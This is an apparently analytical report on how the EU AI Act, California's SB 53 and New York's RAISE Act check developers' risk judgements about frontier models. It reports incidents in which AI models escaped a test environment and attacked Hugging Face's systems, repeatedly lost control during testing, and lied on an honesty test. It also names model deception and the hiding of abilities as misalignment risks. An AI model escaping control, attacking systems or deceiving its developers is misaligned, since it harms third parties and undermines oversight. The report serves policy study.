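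The other exception applies if the provider looks early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Such an exception is hard to avoid while there are few evaluators, but it weakens the duty most in the fields with the fewest specialists, which may include some of the most dangerous fields.

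The result of an external evaluation does not bind the provider. If the provider's own team records 17 successful attacks and the outside team records 24, the provider has to take both results into account, but it still decides how dangerous the model is. If it relies on the lower figure, the AI Office could ask why.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory. Unless it follows a harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

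A provider outside the Code could, for example, set a maximum probability of a specified harm instead of using capability tiers. It would then have to show that this method is adequate. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that providers outside the Code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how those providers worked.

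Signing a code of practice may also reduce a fine. Under *Article 101*, in the text published by the European Commission, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount. A provider that does not sign therefore gives up some procedural advantages, but the Act does not treat its refusal as an infringement.

### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest formal power, under *Article 91*, is to request the documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

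The Commission can request information without first suspecting an infringement. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own work. The information could help the panel decide whether to send an alert about a model.

The answers may show that a provider never ran an important test or ignored a worrying result. But the AI Office still relies on records the provider created, and the records of a weak test are weak evidence even when the provider is honest.

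### Testing the model

The Commission can avoid that dependence by testing the model itself. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, the AI Office can do this after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a classified model. An alert from the scientific panel is one reason to investigate these risks, but the AI Office can also start without an alert.

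Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that runs the model. This can include everything the provider's employees have access to. The provider must not impose technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and performance.

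A tester with the model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing and then find out what it can do without safeguards, whereas a tester with an ordinary customer's account would have to work around its refusals and filters. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, because the provider could otherwise see the questions and train a later version on them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas under the Code it chooses the evaluator it hires.

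### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

An evaluation by the AI Office does not change the provider's determination. The Commission needs *Article 93*, in its published text, to act on the result. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request three types of measure:

- steps to comply with the general duties of model providers, such as documentation
- mitigation of a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
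- restriction of the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall

The Commission's power to require mitigation comes closest to a formal override of the provider's risk judgement. In the earlier example, the model succeeded in 17 of 40 attacks. The provider applied no margin, concluded that the model was below its tier and released it with light safeguards. If the AI Office's experts removed the refusals, gave the model better tools and recorded 26 successes, the Commission could require stronger safeguards, even if the provider still believed its own assessment.

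The Commission would need evidence from the evaluation to support a "serious and substantiated" concern, but it would not have to find that the model is dangerous or prove that it will cause harm. The provider could reply that the experts' tools were unrealistic or that the simulated networks were too easy to attack. No rule in the Act makes the Commission's score prevail automatically, so the outcome would depend on whose test better represents what a determined user could do.

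The Commission can override the practical result by requiring a model's withdrawal, a stronger measure than mitigation. Oddly, Article 93 mentions an evaluation only in connection with mitigation, so on a literal reading the Commission could have a model withdrawn without testing it. But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would have difficulty defending a withdrawal if it had no strong evidence and had not considered milder steps.

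Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that declines a requested measure risks a fine, because Article 101 makes failure to comply a separate ground for one. These powers therefore let the Commission override the provider's judgement in substance. The provider can no longer lawfully act on its own conclusion, even though the Commission does not rewrite its tiers or report.

Part of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to the provider. Those rights normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which would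 often be quicker than arguing about a test.

### Urgent measures

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can use these measures to prevent a provider from making a model available on the market. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

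This requires the Commission to find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The Commission does not need to complete an evaluation first. An obviously inadequate risk assessment might be enough, since Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks. An infringement would be harder to establish if the provider had assessed the risk carefully and the Commission merely thought its conclusion too optimistic.

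The legal basis for interim measures is open to argument. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. A provider could argue that neither authorises a temporary ban. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation merely provides for urgent cases. No court has ruled on this yet.

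### Fines and court review

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused a measure or withheld access to its model. A provider that took proper care therefore cannot be fined just because its risk determination was incorrect. The Commission would have a better case for negligence if the provider ignored its own external evaluators without a reason.

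Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes, and can ask to see the file. The Commission must normally impose the fine within five years of the conduct. A request for information or another investigative step restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

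The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. This power is wider than the Court's usual review of the Commission's technical judgements. It does not cover the Commission's requests for mitigation or withdrawal, which a provider would have to challenge on the ordinary grounds for annulling a decision. A fine punishes the provider for an infringement but leaves the original risk determination in place, and the Commission would still need to use Article 93 to make the provider change its safeguards.

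### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the data-law site of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office still prefers to begin with these dialogues and may use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had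 used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places that post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The legal form of the requests is not entirely clear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule in the AI Act for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, has no separate rule for simple requests. The provider must supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

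The August requests were therefore binding under the wording of the Act, despite their title. In practice, a provider that did not reply would probably get another chance to reply, since Euractiv describes a second request as the step before a fine.

In its requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their summaries of training data, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety and security questions to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. She said the questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or by AI, the access developers give external evaluators, their response to outside safety recommendations, and their monitoring of models after release.

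These questions mostly test whether a provider's safeguards and procedures exist and work. The subjects Mätzler listed did not include where a provider had placed its risk tiers, although the full questionnaires may have asked about this. She reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. By October, an agency report on the Swiss financial news site cash.ch had identified them in its headline as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. According to Boursorama, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission was in close contact with both companies about the incidents, but he gave no details.

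Virkkunen said that a company that describes its system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code, however, would allow release if the company could justify concluding that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. Her remark has no legal force, but it suggests that a provider's public warnings about its own model could attract the Commission's attention.

### Work on outside evaluation

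The Commission's later steps, up to December 2026, concerned the quality of evaluation. At a workshop in July, before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score external evaluators on their expertise and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reported on the workshop in October.

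A scoring system could make it harder for providers to abuse the Code's exception for cases where they can't find qualified evaluators. If the AI Office had publicly rated several biology evaluators as qualified, a provider that claimed to have found none would have to explain why it had not used them. However, the workshop report sets out the AI Office's current views and is not binding.

On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation, planned for January 2027. Embedded evaluation gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine things that a short test before release would probably miss, such as a model that the company uses only internally or a team's response to an unwelcome test result.

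In its call, the AI Office asked who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay, what they may publish and when a provider may delay or redact their findings. Long access can make evaluators dependent on the company they examine, so the office raised the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. It did not propose letting evaluators decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

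No evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 had become public by early December 2026. The Commission had used its power to ask questions, but there was no public case in which it had rejected a provider's judgement of risk.

### Whether the Commission can check the providers' work

The obvious criticism is that providers assess their own models. They choose the tiers and the margins, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. An external evaluator can disagree but cannot stop a release.

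Under the Act, the Commission can repeat the provider's test with the same access as the provider's staff and impose safeguards if it finds serious cause for concern. This is a much stronger check than a right to read the provider's report. It could also influence providers the Commission never evaluates, because a company has less to gain from a lenient test if it expects the Commission to repeat it.

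The deterrent depends on providers believing that the Commission can carry out such a test. Public evidence of its capacity is limited. The Brussels Times reported that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 members, whom it can appoint as evaluators without a public call. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to a particular model. But these announcements don't include how many staff can evaluate a frontier model.

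Even a well-staffed AI Office would have to choose what to examine. If 30 models were in the class, the Code's four compulsory risks alone would produce 120 combinations of model and risk. Some could need laboratory trials or weeks of specialist work, and providers would keep releasing new versions in the meantime. The Office can reasonably concentrate on the most capable models and on cases where an incident, an alert or an odd answer gives it a reason to look.

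The Commission can appoint outside experts to add capacity, but it and the providers hire from the same small group. Organisations often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them, and those contracts count against their independence when the Commission wants to appoint them. As providers make more use of external evaluators, as the Code requires, fewer experienced evaluators may remain without such ties.

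The Commission's override can also come too late. A signatory normally has to give the AI Office its report only by the time of release, so a Commission evaluation prompted by that report would begin when people were already using the model. Withdrawal can still work if the model runs on the provider's own servers, but not if the provider has published the weights, because users can keep their copies.

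## California's SB 53 and thresholds written by the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it uses training compute to decide which models to cover and leaves the developer to judge how dangerous a covered model is. It makes large developers publish their own safety rules and lets the state's Attorney General sue those that break them. The European Commission can test a model or require stronger safeguards, but SB 53 gives no authority a similar power.

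### What the statute fixes

The Legislature wrote the scope thresholds into the statute. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

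A laboratory with revenue of $300 million therefore counts as large if its parent company earns another $300 million. A company that passes $500 million for the first time in 2026 does not count as large until 2027.

Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total, as in the EU. But under the definition in AGORA's copy of the statute, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's published model would therefore probably fall outside the law, however capable the resulting model is.

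The developer counts its own compute and does not have to report the total to anyone. California has no equivalent of the EU's exceptions or designations, so the law covers a model above 10^26 operations even if it is harmless, and no official can bring in a dangerous model below that figure. The Legislature recognized this gap when it found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

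The statute also fixes which harms count. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
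- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition considerably. The first item covers the risk that a criminal uses a model to help make a nerve agent. But if a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the risk may not fall under any item, because a human supervised the attack. A developer could therefore argue that its framework need not cover models that only help human hackers.

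### What it leaves to the developer

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists among them how the company sets and applies the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk.

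SB 53 leaves the risk thresholds to the company by describing them as those "used by the large frontier developer." The law does not specify their level or which tests to use, and it does not require a margin for error. The company can choose whether to use several tiers.

Under SB 53, as under the EU's Code of Practice, two companies could set different thresholds for the same test and both comply. But the Code also requires state-of-the-art methods and a safety margin. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to incorporating recognised standards and industry best practices into its framework, but does not specify any it must adopt.

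The other subjects include safeguards, the decision to release a model, the use of outside assessors and the risks from the company's own use of its models. The law does not forbid releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. Such a ban exists only if the company has put one in its framework.

A framework with no thresholds would be difficult to defend. The statute is written on the assumption that the developer uses some, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". No court has decided how vague a threshold can be before the document stops complying.

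### How the developer's words become binding

The duty to comply turns company policy into a legal obligation. Suppose a framework states that the company will not release a model that succeeds in at least 20 of 40 simulated attacks until outside experts have tested its filters. If the model succeeds in 22 and the company releases it without that test, the company has broken the law even if nobody is harmed. The Attorney General would have to prove what the framework required and what the company did, but not that the model was dangerous.

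SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they have followed their frameworks.

A developer has a defence if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless statement would fail the second condition. The defence applies only to statements. If a developer honestly misreads its framework and omits a required safeguard, the defence may excuse its statement that it complied, but not the omission.

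The law requires several kinds of disclosure, which could help the authorities or the public notice a breach:

| Disclosure | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, which for a large developer includes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
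| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The public sees summaries rather than full test results, and a company may redact the summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the redacted information for five years.

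The company's framework also describes how the company decides when an update is substantial enough to need a new report. These decisions can be contentious. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher discusses an update to "Deep Think", a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, and later added that it had run further safety tests before the launch. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety commitments and often accuses companies of breaking them.

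The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A model that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone might not meet this definition. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the following month, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls".

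Employees may be the state's best source of information about a misapplied threshold, because they can see the tests behind the public summary. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers without these responsibilities must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

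Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The statute does not define how to count violations, so releasing a model without a required safeguard could be one violation or many. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

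### What no California authority can do

SB 53 does not let any California authority override a developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and pass it to the Governor or other agencies, but it cannot reject the company's risk assessment. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, but cannot overrule its finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. A developer does not need approval to release a model, and SB 53 gives no official the power to stop or reverse the release.

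SB 53 does not give officials access to models for testing. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 20 successful attacks, tests with poor tools, records 12 and releases the model. If its framework specified better tools, the company has broken it. If the framework left the choice of tools open, the Attorney General would have a much weaker case. An outside expert who recorded 26 successes might help show that the company's public claims were unreasonable, but the expert's score would not replace the company's. In the EU, the Commission could require stronger safeguards if its own evaluation produced a similar result.

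### Changing a threshold

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change its thresholds at any time without anyone's consent. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently justify raising a threshold by saying that its competitors were releasing similar models.

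The 30-day period could leave outsiders judging a release against rules that the company no longer uses. On a literal reading, a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old framework remained binding until the company published the new one, but the statute does not settle the point.

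Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a company can change its commitments. Gallagher describes the earlier versions as promises that Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is useful evidence of a developer's conflict of interest because it comes from inside the company and describes pressure on how the company judges its own models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a commercial reason for the change. He told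 *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

SB 53 would have allowed this rewrite even if the policy had been Anthropic's statutory framework. The company would only have had to publish and explain the new version. But Gallagher reports that Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. That framework defines risk tiers but, in Gallagher's account, does not attach binding safeguards to them.

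On this account, Anthropic made its more detailed promises in a voluntary document that the duty to comply did not cover. The law permits this. However, the ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers any public statement the company makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore lawfully abandon a safeguard in the policy, as long as it did not claim to be still following it.

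Changing the scope thresholds is much slower. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The Legislature would then have to pass a new law to change the definitions. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk or the companies' own thresholds.

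Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for this lack of "updateability". The advocacy group wants a federal law to let agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. New York has taken part of this approach by giving a regulator rulemaking power.

### The contrast with SB 1047

In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

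The board could therefore have blocked a new threshold, but the agency would have had to propose it. The final text did not let the board decide whether a particular model had crossed the threshold. The $100 million cost condition would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the law to a model that cost less by lowering the compute figure.

A sharper difference is that SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, while SB 53 contains no such standard. Under SB 1047, developers would still have written their own safety protocols and assessed their own models, but the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. A judge could therefore have found a model too dangerous to release even if the developer had followed its own protocol.

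The Future of Privacy Forum lists other provisions that were left out of SB 53, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. In his veto statement, Newsom called for regulation informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then set up the expert working group whose report preceded SB 53. The change of approach reduced the risk of writing a bad safety standard into law, but left California with no safety standard it could enforce against a company with a weak framework.

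### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main risk levels, High and Critical. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, treats the model as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched with this rating.

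The disagreement was about what the rating required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High until safeguards are in place. Some safeguards protect against misuse by customers, and others against misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or hiding its abilities.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI rejected the allegation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company interpreted the extra safeguards as required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown this ability in the model, and its internal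 experts agreed with the result.

OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged in the safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

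The Midas Project also challenged OpenAI's factual claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It argued that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to assess this ability and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI had therefore made two judgements in its own favour. It interpreted the rule as depending on long-range autonomy, and then found that the model did not have enough of it. The evidence for the second judgement was weak. OpenAI had given the model a High rating as a precaution, without definitive proof, and the same caution about autonomy would have led to the opposite result.

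If the Attorney General sued under SB 53, a judge would interpret the company's framework, and the statute does not require the judge to defer to the company's interpretation. OpenAI's clarification would probably carry limited weight because OpenAI issued it with the model whose release it was meant to justify. If the clarification changed the framework's meaning, it may also have been a material change, in which case OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification for the change.

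A court would also have to decide which document was binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*). SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes to meet the statute, so the Preparedness Framework would be enforceable if OpenAI had adopted it for that purpose.

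In practice, a developer's interpretation stands until the Attorney General challenges it. After the allegation, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex release had become public by early December 2026. The lack of a public finding does not show that the office accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

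The Hugging Face attack in July raised the question again, this time about the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

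Calvin told Nolan that the models involved appeared to meet this description, as did Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder. But Johnston acknowledged that the framework required exploits "of all severity levels", and that those used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it would publish a technical report after its review. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly have applied its February argument about autonomy to them. But their behaviour does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model, had the same ability.

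### The first lawsuit relied on older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It was the first lawsuit by any state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The investigation had begun earlier. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release from the California Attorney General's Office reproduced on 2 October, announced that Bonta had served the company with a subpoena the day before. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

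On its opening page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as the basis for the action, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used an insecure environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the last allegation could also support a claim under SB 53.

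SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and the older laws have practical advantages for the state. It can rely on any misleading public assurance about safety, whether or not the assurance appears in a framework, and it can seek more than a penalty. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its conduct and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, a defendant would need to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

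If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to test its models more safely, which could restrict the company far more than a fine under SB 53. But the judge would be ruling on deception, unfair business practices or a public nuisance. The state would not have to prove that a model had crossed a risk threshold, and a victory would not give California a general power to decide when a model has crossed one.

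The complaint also shows how much an investigator may depend on the company for information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of some messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported any of these events to the Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, that office must publish anonymised summaries, which may reveal the number of incidents but not necessarily the companies involved.

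OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the claims, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

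### Whether binding a company to its own words is enough

Supporters of California's approach think it is too early for the state to write detailed safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. A company can improve its tests as soon as it learns something, without waiting for the state to update a regulation, which might take years.

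The law may also produce the evidence needed for better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, defends SB 53 mainly for this reason. Companies choose their methods and disclose what they find, and governments can use the results to write later policies. The report says the law also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That is a generous reading, because the statute lets officials review reports but not test models. The report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

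The main weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards. One had promised to get an outside review before releasing any model that succeeded in 20 of 40 attacks, and it skipped the review. The other had promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations" when tests raised concerns, and it held a meeting to discuss them. The first company has broken the law and the second probably has not. The first company's lawyer would have good reason to recommend vaguer wording next year.

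Evidence suggests that this problem is real, although much of it comes from critics of the companies. It includes Gallagher's description of Anthropic's two documents and OpenAI's use of ambiguity to defend the GPT-5.3-Codex release. But a specific promise can also fail. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, it released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If a large developer's statutory framework contained such a rule today, the Attorney General could ask a court to reject that explanation.

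SB 53 therefore gives some force to specific promises and makes it riskier for a company to lie about keeping them. It does much less to strengthen promises that were weak from the start. Johnston told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and communicates honestly.

Independent audits would help only partly. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its framework, and California passed further legislation on this in 2026, but a company can easily follow a weak framework. Gallagher therefore favours minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves, and points to financial accounting as an example. In the United States, an expert non-profit body writes the accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies must follow them.

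A similar body for AI could update its standards faster than a legislature, which would partly answer Ball's objection. It would still have to find experts independent of the developers and agree on tests for capabilities that even the developers struggle to measure.

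## New York's RAISE Act and a regulator with rulemaking power

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested in practice. Like California's SB 53, it leaves large frontier developers to set their own risk thresholds and decide whether their models cross them. The main difference is that New York gives a state regulator a general power to write rules. The wording of that power suggests that the regulator could demand far more information about how a developer judged its model, but could not replace the developer's judgement with its own.

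### The ban in the June 2025 bill

The Legislature first passed a stricter bill, in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with limited human intervention.

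The developer would still have tested its own model and made the first decision. But the Attorney General could have sued, and a judge would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable and could have ruled against the developer even if it had followed its own safety protocol exactly.

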